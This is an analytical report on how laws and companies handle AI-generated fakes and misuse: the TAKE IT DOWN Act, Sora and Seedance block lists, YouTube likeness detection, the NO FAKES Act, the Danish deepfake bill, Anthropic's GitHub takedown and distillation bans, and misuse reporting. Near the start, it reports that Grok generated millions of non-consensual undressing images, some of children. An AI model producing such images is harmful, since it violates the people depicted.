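Prosecutors have been more active in enforcing the Act's criminal section. In April 2026 James Strahler became the first person convicted under it when he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. According to NCOSE, an anti-pornography group that lobbied for the law, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims with calls and messages (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026). A court sentenced him to 15 years in September, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). The Act's maximum is two years for an offence against an adult and three for one against a child, so much of the sentence presumably reflects his other crimes, which included threats of violence.

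Federal authorities also seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that were publishing hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic images and videos of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists heads of state, royalty and legislators among them. Removal requests work worst against sites like these, whose whole business is the images that victims want removed. The seizure cut off both domains without any of the women having to find her picture and file a form. It doesn't delete the files, and the operators may be able to publish them under another domain name.

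### Which AI tools the Act covers

In early 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Record reports that Grok posted millions of such images, including some of children. Ms. Magazine reports that victims' requests for removal apparently went unanswered. X had no duty under the Act to answer them until 19 May. By then it had announced new reporting tools.

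If the same thing happened now, the Act would clearly apply to X. A "covered platform" must serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, as X does, or publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The removal duty extends to any such image "published on the covered platform", so it shouldn't matter that Grok rather than a user made the picture.

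It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a chatbot that people use privately. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the definition of a covered platform applies to each service separately, not to the company as a whole. On that view, X could be a covered platform while a standalone Grok app was not, because the app mostly produces answers for one person at a time. The alternative condition might not cover the app either, if intimate images of real people were an occasional misuse and not part of its regular business.

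Nudify tools fit that alternative condition much better, because their business is undressing people in photographs. The FTC's warning quotes the whole definition without specifying which part applies. But the removal duty does little about the harm these tools cause, because a user typically makes an image and posts it somewhere else, and the victim finds the copy on a social network without knowing which tool produced it. Under this section of the Act, a nudify company could add a removal form, answer every request within 48 hours, and keep selling the same software.

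Many of the Grok pictures would also have been outside the Act because they showed people in bikinis or underwear. In CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, Samir Jain of CDT explains that a nude picture may legally be an intimate depiction, but a picture of someone in a bikini may not. The article suggests that victims could rely on the ban on digital forgeries instead, but this looks mistaken, since the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate depiction. A woman whom Grok had put in a bikini would have no right to removal under this law, even though she would know that she had not consented.

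Jain also questioned whether the government would enforce the law against Musk, an ally of the president. Trump had already fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Although victims choose which images to report, the FTC decides which platforms to punish for ignoring those reports, and victims have no obvious way under the Act to challenge its decisions.

Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself, which would help people who never discover that a fake of them exists. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, thinks such apps deserve to be shunned but expects xAI to have a good case because he considers the ban far too broad.

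## Rights holders and depicted people as deciders at AI image and video generators

The Take It Down Act applies to a picture that somebody has already published. The developer of an image or video generator can act earlier by making the tool refuse to produce a particular character, face or voice.

When a generator refuses a request, there is no image or video to review, so the user has nothing to restore with a counter-notice. When a platform removes a file, the user can point to what was removed, as Goldman could when he had to show Scribd that his file was a court order. A generator's block also applies to every later request, whatever the user's purpose. A block on Mickey Mouse stops both an infringing cartoon and a sketch about Disney's ticket prices. Content ID also acts on instructions given in advance, but the uploader has an actual video to defend.

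The earlier model, with the same invented losses, allows a rough comparison. Suppose that 80 per cent of requests for a character would infringe copyright and the rest would be lawful commentary. Allowing everything then produces an average loss of 80 per request, while blocking everything produces 12, so blocking is clearly better. Checking each finished video would be better still if the reviewer never made mistakes and each check added a loss of 5. But real reviewers often misjudge parody. A loss of 60 is also probably too high for a refusal, because the user can still draw the sketch or try another tool, though switching tools becomes harder if every generator uses the same list of blocked characters.

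### Sora 2's two rules

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own sharing app, at the end of September 2025, according to Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI CEO says Sora 2's content moderation will improve 'soon'*. It launched with opposite rules for people and for characters, and people had to opt in. Users could record their own likeness as a "cameo" and choose who could use it. The model would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*.

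Owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out of Sora 2, and they could not do so for everything they owned at once. OpenAI offered a form for copyright disputes, and its head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, said it would block characters on request and respond to takedown requests. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* notes that OpenAI had argued against opt-out rules for AI training, saying they posed "significant implementation challenges". The article suggests that blocking named characters may be easier than removing them from the training data.

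Users quickly filled the app with videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario. One showed SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech. According to a news report quoted by Currier (2025), others showed characters with deepfakes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some criticised the company's approach to copyright. The critical videos could reasonably be called commentary, but they comment more on OpenAI than on the characters' owners, which makes a fair use defence harder.

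Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, Cartoon Brew reported. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the character videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits. On 3 October, within days of the launch, Altman promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for people. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to appear.

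No court had ruled by then. OpenAI had good reason to give way, because a company whose model makes the video may be the direct infringer. Section 512 and the *Cox* ruling both concern liability for what customers do, so neither is an obvious defence when the company's own model generated SpongeBob.

### Requests from actors and estates

The opt-in rule for faces sometimes failed. Videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in the app although he had not opted in, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. In a joint statement on 20 October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret for the videos and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston did not have to report individual videos, and nobody had to judge whether any were satire, because OpenAI had already promised not to make them.

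The rule also did not cover people who had died. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful, and in mid-October OpenAI paused all depictions of him at the estate's request. In a joint announcement, OpenAI and the estate acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to exclude those people's likenesses.

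This is a large concession. The King estate was right that many of the videos were crude, but banning only those would have been narrower than banning all depictions of him. Heirs also have their own interests. In the 1990s, the estate sued CBS over a documentary that used the "I Have a Dream" speech. A family can say whether a video hurts them, but their view of which historical portrayals are fair deserves no special weight.

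### The Disney licence and Sora's closure

In December 2025 Disney agreed to a three-year licence that would have let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters, and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices, so Disney could approve the use of a character's costume but not the likeness of the actor who wore it.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, before Disney had completed the investment, according to 超聚焦 (2026) in *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了*. The column cites insiders who said Sora was using too many of the chips that more profitable products needed. In August Disney agreed with another partner, TikTok, to put fan-made shorts on Disney+, according to Lang (2026) in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*.

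Sora may return. In October OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a start-up that would sell it as a professional film tool. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, reports that the terms were unsettled and that it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. OpenAI made the promises to Cranston, the King estate and character owners, so a new operator would have to adopt them or make its own. A person who relies on a company's block list has to start again with each generator, and perhaps whenever a generator changes owner.

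### Studio demands over Seedance

In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released the video model Seedance 2.0. An AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon spread widely. Disney sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters, Paramount sent its own, and the studios' trade association publicly called on the company to stop.

ByteDance said within days that it would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. It had already suspended a feature that could produce a person's voice from a photograph of their face. When it brought the model to its video editor CapCut in March, it said the tool would not make videos from pictures of real faces and would block unauthorised use of protected characters.

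A ban on real faces also stops users from animating photographs of themselves, a use that film studios have no right to object to. But the ban is simpler to enforce than a consent check, and it protects people who have never heard of Seedance.

Unlike a copyright notice, a studio's letter can cover a whole catalogue without listing any files, so the developer has to guess which outputs would satisfy the studio. A large studio can also credibly threaten to sue, but an illustrator with one popular character usually can't and will probably have to use a form like the one OpenAI offered.

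### How YouTube handles imitations

YouTube's process for AI imitations gives the depicted person less power. Since 2024 people have been able to file a privacy complaint about a video that uses AI to imitate their face or voice. The person must generally complain for themselves, with exceptions for children and the dead, for example. YouTube then weighs several factors:

- whether the video is realistic, and whether viewers can uniquely identify the person;
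- whether the uploader disclosed that it is altered or synthetic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or something else of public interest;
- whether it shows a well-known person in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

YouTube may give the uploader 48 hours to edit or delete the video before it reviews the complaint.

In October 2025 YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme. A creator proves their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. Software then looks for that face in other people's uploads and lists possible matches, which can include genuine clips of the creator. The creator decides which to report. YouTube then applies its privacy rules to the request, so a likeness match, unlike a Content ID match, does not block anything by itself.

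This divides the work sensibly. Software searches for possible fakes, creators identify which videos are fake and which ones matter, and YouTube considers whether a fake is satire. But creators must give YouTube biometric data to be protected from misuse of their faces, and YouTube is not a fully neutral decider because it earns advertising money from popular videos. A fake also stays online while the complaint is pending, which may be long enough for somebody to lose their savings to a fraudulent investment advert.

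### The NO FAKES Act and Denmark's bill

Lawmakers in the United States and Denmark have proposed giving people a legal right against imitations of themselves. As far as is publicly known, neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

| | US NO FAKES Act | Danish bill |
|---|---|---|
| Latest known stage | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, which sent it to the full Senate | The culture minister introduced it on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year |
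| What it protects | A person's voice and visual likeness | Appearance, voice and other physical characteristics, plus artists' performances |
| What the person can demand | That platforms remove replicas they have not licensed | That platforms remove realistic imitations shared without consent |
| Where removal applies | The United States | Denmark |

The American bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Protection now varies by state, and according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, some states have no right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's identity. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as remove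 them on request.

The version introduced in 2025 exempted news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody. It also covered a tool only if it was designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. If the 2026 text keeps that limit, a singer could demand that a video site remove a fake but could not force a general-purpose generator to stop making such fakes. The blocks at Sora and Seedance would still depend on pressure and the companies' goodwill.

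A platform facing $750,000 would probably not consider the parody exemption carefully. Trendacosta (2026) makes a similar objection for EFF in *Tell Congress*, arguing that the bill would add another layer of censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators on the committee also had First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote.

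Denmark's bill works through the DSA. At present, the sender of a notice may have to show defamation or identity theft, which is difficult. With the new right, the sender could write that the video is a realistic imitation of them and that they did not agree to it. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, reports that Danish lawyers welcomed the extra certainty, but some experts saw little added value in a new right and preferred enforcing existing laws. She notes that large platforms would only have to block the material in Denmark, so an imitation of a Danish singer could stay up in Sweden.

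The English text of an earlier draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, prohibits making an imitation "available to the public" but not creating one, so it gives nobody the right to have a generator block imitations. The protection lasts for 50 years after the person's death and covers foreigners as well as Danes. The draft seems to leave the general protection out of the Copyright Act's list of criminal offences, which fits the government's stated aim of getting imitations removed.

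The draft exempts imitations that are mainly satire, parody or social criticism, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that the misinformation exception would make protection for satire unclear, because Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. The parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) raised this concern with the minister in *Spørgsmål 29*. The bill keeps both the exemption and the misinformation exception, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

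The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, says courts will decide what counts as satire. But a notice goes to the platform first, and most disputes will probably end there. Danish satirists have one advantage over American ones, because EU hosts risk less than American hosts by leaving up doubtful content, which usually includes plausible jokes.

Another dispute concerns the choice of copyright law. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the Danish plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. European personality rights traditionally cannot be transferred, as Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) explains, whereas copyright exists largely so that people can sell and license works. If a singer can license the right to her voice, a record company may end up deciding when to send takedown notices, and it may object to imitations she finds funny.

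### Prior consent and room for commentary

Performers have a strong case for requiring prior consent. Their face and voice are how they earn a living, and a good enough imitation competes with them for work. Removing a fake after a million people have watched it does little to correct what they now believe. An opt-out rule also expects an actor to find and write to every generator, including new ones as they are released. A person knows whether they have consented, and a developer can record it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, argued that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" and included students and ordinary people among those the bill should protect, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

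The case for leaving room for commentary is that the people most worth mocking are the least likely to agree to it. A politician who can veto every imitation of themselves can veto satire, and if a generator blocks the request, nobody sees the joke. Stampe's experience shows how hard it would be for the depicted person to judge fairly. Somebody turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking. She told B.T. (*Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026) that it felt very intrusive, even if such a video is labelled as satire. Her reaction is reasonable, but it is also why she should not decide. Her other example, hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge, is a much better argument for the law.

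French criminal law draws a line that may be easier to apply. It covers AI-made imitations shared without consent unless they are obviously artificial or labelled as such, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). It would normally cover a convincing, unlabelled fake confession but not a labelled caricature of a president. A label does not help a woman shown in a fake nude, which France treats as a separate offence, or an actor who loses a job to their own replica.

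With fictional characters, the harm is mostly lost sales and an annoyed owner, since a fake SpongeBob speech doesn't make anyone believe that SpongeBob said something shameful. A studio therefore has a weaker claim than an actor to rule out uses in advance. Sora's launch rule reflected part of this difference by requiring consent for faces but not for characters. However, it wrongly let users copy characters wholesale while making owners object one character at a time. After 3 October, owners got nearly the same power as depicted people, and users who wanted to make fun of a character had no way to argue that their video was lawful.

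## AI developers enforcing their own claims

AI developers can also be the harmed party. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent a copyright notice to have leaked software removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. It also banned accounts that it said rival labs were using to copy Claude's abilities. GitHub could have questioned the notice, but nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the bans.

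### One notice, 8,100 repositories

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included an internal file in a release of Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the program's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. A security researcher noticed it, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

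Each project on GitHub is stored in a repository, which contains its files and their history. A fork is a user's own copy of somebody else's repository, and people often make one just to propose a change to the original. A repository, its forks and the forks of those forks make up a network.

Anthropic sent GitHub a notice naming one repository that contained the leaked code and 96 of its forks. GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories.

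GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of over-removal. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), it promised to stop disabling forks automatically when it took down the original, unless the notice explicitly included them. But its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which are hard to review in full. GitHub may disable the whole network if the claimant swears under penalty of perjury that it has reviewed a "representative number" of forks and believes that all or most infringe as much as the original. GitHub does not investigate forks itself, according to its *DMCA Takedown Policy*.

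PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic made this claim about most of the forks and also stated that the entire original repository infringed. When a claimant objects to only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to fix the problem before disabling anything. Because Anthropic objected to the entire repository, the owners of these forks presumably got no such warning.

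The exception has a sensible purpose, because forks of a leaked program are mostly exact copies and new ones appear faster than a claimant can list them. Its weakness is that GitHub's guide doesn't explain how to choose the sample of forks. If Anthropic had picked 96 forks at random and found leaked code in every one, it could have been fairly confident that no more than about 3 per cent of the network had no leaked code, though that would still be roughly 250 repositories. But somebody searching for leaked code will find forks that contain it, and can't conclude much from them about the others.

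Anthropic (2025) had used the same wording in a March 2025 notice about copies of Claude Code. That notice listed fewer than 200 forks, and GitHub disabled 438 repositories. The notice had listed over a third of that network, compared with about 1 per cent in 2026.

### Two accounts of the mistake

Many of the disabled forks contained no leaked code. One developer had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which Anthropic invites people to use. Another developer's fork contained only skills (reusable instructions for the assistant), examples and documentation.

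In TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the takedown reached further than the company intended because the repository named in the notice belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's public one. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of Ars Technica's report, attributes the takedown's breadth to Anthropic's claim that many forks were infringing. It also quotes an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, who called the episode "a communication mistake".

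These accounts are compatible. Innocent forks were in the network because of the connection to the public repository, and GitHub disabled them because of the claim about most forks. Without that claim, GitHub's policy would have limited the takedown to the listed repositories. It is unclear why Anthropic included the claim if it wanted to remove only 97 repositories. GitHub could also have chosen not to disable the network, since under its policy it "may consider" doing so. A quick check of where the network began would probably have revealed the problem.

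The takedown probably did not break US law, because section 512 does not penalise an honest mistake. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called it illegal. Anthropic's position would be weaker if nobody had reviewed a representative number of forks, but there is no public evidence of that.

### How the forks came back

The owners of the disabled forks complained on social media, and technology reporters began asking about it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic withdrew its claim against everything except the named repository and the 96 listed forks, and GitHub restored the rest. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, says that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours. (Despite her title, TechCrunch reports a single notice that GitHub applied to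 8,100 repositories.)

The correction was fast, but it depended on the claimant, as in the Scribd case. It may also have restored too much, since any unlisted forks that contained leaked code presumably came back too.

If only one developer had been affected, that developer would have had to rely on a counter-notice, which involves a two-week wait and the risk of a lawsuit. Here, thousands of people had the same complaint at once, some of them had large audiences, and the claimant sells its product to programmers. A small software company could have disabled a large network with the same claim, but reporters would have been much less likely to notice the mistake, and the company would have had less reason to correct it quickly.

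Large takedowns of this kind make up much of GitHub's total. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that in 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories. Nearly half came down in two months, which TorrentFreak attributes to a few bulk complaints against projects with many forks.

No neutral party considered whether Anthropic owned a valid copyright in Claude Code. Jenkins notes that Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of it, and US law doesn't protect machine-generated work without enough human authorship. GitHub tells claimants that it "Isn't The Judge" of such questions. Anthropic appears to have taken no action against Claw-Code, a project that used AI to rewrite the leaked program in another programming language. It was still online a month later, and no court had decided whether it infringed.

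### Bans for distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that the three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company said this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell commercial access to Claude in China.

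Anthropic found the accounts, decided that they broke its rules and could close them itself. A developer whose fork GitHub disabled after the notice could at least ask GitHub to restore it, but a banned customer's appeal goes to Anthropic.

The figures have grown since then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic wrote to US senators in June, attributing 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba's Qwen lab. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* summarises further figures that Anthropic published in September.

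| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not among the figures EconoTimes gives |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
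| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods, but one is five times the other. Use may have surged in July, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after writing to the senators.

#### The evidence against the labs

Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence from IP addresses, details attached to requests, and shared infrastructure. Some of the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

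The links to named people are the strongest evidence here, if they are accurate. Shared payments and synchronised requests show that somebody coordinated the accounts, but not who. Anthropic says labs reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to many customers. It says one service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the exchanges in these totals could therefore have come from the services' other customers.

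The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic acknowledges that a single prompt may look harmless and that the pattern appears only across hundreds of accounts. It therefore has to judge an account partly by its links to other accounts, as GitHub did with the forks. An honest customer who bought access through a reseller that distillers also use could look much the same as a distiller.

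Anthropic wrote in its post that it was publishing the evidence for everyone with a stake in the outcome. But the post describes the kinds of evidence and does not reproduce the logs, so readers cannot check the conclusions and an accused lab would struggle to rebut them.

#### Replies and outside checks

The accused companies have said little. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the first three had replied publicly by the time it was published. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a lawyer might advise it whether or not a company was guilty.

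*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees about the technique, but its complaint is about fake accounts and large-scale covert use, which the ministry's argument does not address.

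The closest thing to an outside check was a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), they also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

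This supports Anthropic's account and also covers other developers' models, but it is not fully independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so some of the evidence may be the same, and the US government is not neutral in a technology contest with China. Anthropic also said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but those partners may also compete with the accused labs.

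### Victim, investigator and judge

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it also used the accusation to argue for a policy it already supported. In the February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips. It also suggested that the labs' rapid progress depended significantly on American models and was therefore poor evidence that the controls had failed. That may be true, but others should test this explanation too, because Anthropic benefits from it.

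Anthropic also wrote the rules it is enforcing. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains why learning from another model's answers may not infringe copyright, so Anthropic's clearest complaint is that the labs broke its contract and lied to get access. Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison is embarrassing for the company but has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake.

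A mistaken ban loses Anthropic a customer, which gives it one incentive to be careful that a sender of copyright notices lacks. That incentive is weaker for small customers, whose subscriptions are worth little to Anthropic but who may depend on Claude for work.

Anthropic also has good reasons to act before anyone outside can review the case. It cannot recall answers that a rival has already collected, and by Anthropic's September figures, DeepSeek's accounts drew about 860,000 exchanges a day. If a ban had to wait ten business days, as restoring a file does after a copyright counter-notice, the 14-day campaign would have ended before the ban took effect. Showing suspects the evidence in advance would also teach them how to avoid detection. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep safeguards against using AI to develop bioweapons, though the commercial reason for acting quickly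 would be enough without this.

Faster enforcement still affects honest users. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's claim that by October its new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, and that its automated filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. If the filters blocked 0.1 per cent of harmless requests and 95 per cent of distillation requests, and one request in a thousand was distillation (the last two figures are invented), about half of the blocked requests would be harmless. The real share could be much lower, but outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing how common distillation is. On 24 September Anthropic also resumed charging for some blocked requests, so customers may be charged for harmless requests blocked by mistake.

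The case for speed applies to the bans more than to the accusations. Anthropic can justify closing an account by showing that it is fraudulent or breaks the regional rules, even if it blames the wrong lab. Naming Alibaba to senators is different because it could lead to a government penalty, which would last much longer than a closed account. Lawfare reports that Anthropic's letter suggested the United States should "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. There is time to let someone without a competing product examine the logs before any penalty.

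## How OpenAI and Anthropic handle misuse reports

Anthropic could ban accounts for distillation because it had the logs. Someone outside the company has much less evidence. A woman whose employer receives a page of false accusations about her may suspect that her former partner wrote it with ChatGPT, but she can't see the conversation or the account, and she can't be sure that a chatbot was involved. She can send OpenAI a misuse report, but OpenAI has to find the rest of the evidence.

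### Where a report can go

OpenAI and Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* list different channels for different kinds of content.

| What the report concerns | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in the reporter's own chat | Thumbs-down button, then "Safety or Legal concern" | Thumbs-down button, or an email to the user safety team |
| A conversation that somebody shared by link | Report button or web form | Report button or web form |
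| A custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular task | Report button, with a separate form for trademark disputes | None listed |
| An advert | Report button on the advert | None listed |
| A website that appears in the chatbot's search results | Web form | Email from the site's owner, with proof of ownership |
| Content that may be illegal | Web form, plus one for notices under EU law | Web form |

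Most of these channels are designed for reporting something on the company's own service, such as a shared link or a custom GPT. The woman in the example has a page of text that was emailed to her employer. Only the general web form suits her, and neither company's guidance explains what evidence to attach when the text appears outside the service.

The copyright channel has the same limitation. Anthropic's *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property* requires nearly the same six items as section 512, including where the material is "located on the platform". A novelist who finds passages from her book in an ebook that somebody wrote with Claude cannot give a location on the platform, because the ebook is sold elsewhere. Anthropic also requires senders to swear under penalty of perjury that the information in the notice is accurate, while section 512 applies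 that penalty only to the claim that they represent the owner.

### One report, step by step

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company aims to review outside reports "as quickly as possible", but it sets no deadline. Anthropic's guidance for reporters doesn't mention timing. Neither company explains how it decides which reports to read first, so a reporter can't tell whether a threat of violence would be reviewed before a complaint about a rude answer.

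The company must then find the account, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes how it does this. A shared link would presumably identify the account. If the report includes only the text, OpenAI would probably have to search stored conversations for matching passages or look for an account in the former partner's name. This could easily fail, since he may have edited the text or used a rival company's model. He may also have used an app that reaches the model through the API, the interface that lets other businesses build products on it. OpenAI's direct customer would then be the app's owner, who may be the only one able to identify him.

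OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated systems and a trained team review reports, but doesn't explain which reports a person reviews. According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, reviewers first check whether the content breaks OpenAI's own terms and policies. They consider the law only if it doesn't and the reporter has alleged a legal violation. Human reviewers typically identify the violations that can lead to an account's closure, but an automated system also counts each account's violations, sends warnings, and can contribute to closing the account. Anthropic describes its automated detection at some length, but doesn't say who reads reports from outside the company.

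Checking reports against the company's own rules first is convenient because those rules are the same everywhere and usually stricter than the law. But the reporter may never learn whether the content was illegal, and one trusted flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues complained about this. Every action OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024 was based on its terms.

OpenAI can then impose penalties such as warning the user, blocking the sharing of a conversation or closing the account. It says it considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's past conduct. It bans individual users only "in a very limited set of circumstances". Anthropic can warn users, or suspend or close their accounts. None of these penalties affects the page the employer has already received.

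#### Who hears about the result

OpenAI tells reporters, "as appropriate", whether it took action, and it "may" give the penalised user details and reasons. Anthropic says it warns users who seem to be breaking its rules, but it doesn't say whether it tells reporters what happened.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI replies to reports of harmful answers. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers opened an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, asked ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful answers individually through the web form. Within two weeks the account had received one reply, which came seven days after the reports and did not identify which report it answered.

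The test was small, and the group that ran it campaigns against the harms it was reporting. Twenty reports from one account on one day may have looked like duplicates, and a missing reply doesn't show that nobody read them. It isn't clear that OpenAI broke EU law, because Article 16 of the DSA concerns illegal content and harmful advice is often legal. But a parent who had reported a dangerous answer would have learned nothing from OpenAI's silence, and little more from the single reply.

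#### Who can appeal

Users penalised by either company can appeal. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service, and said in its 2024 report that a person reviews appeals against closed accounts. Anthropic requires banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch. Its banned users can delete their accounts and can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

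Neither company describes an equivalent appeal for the person who sent the report. The DSA lets people who report content to online platforms contest a refusal, and OpenAI says EU users can challenge "certain" decisions this way. However, it is unclear how far that right applies to private chats.

People who report misuse can be penalised too. OpenAI warns that "manifestly unfounded notices" may "result in action", without saying what kind of action or how many bad notices it takes. Anthropic's policy is more precise and follows the DSA closely. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. OpenAI's vaguer wording could discourage a nervous victim who isn't certain that ChatGPT was involved, though neither policy would probably deter a competitor who opens a new account for each complaint.

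### Why a website is easier to report

When a host receives a notice about a web page, it can open the page and see what the claimant saw, though judging the claim may still be difficult, as it is with fair use. Being able to check the page doesn't stop people from abusing the process. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit copyright and DSA procedures.

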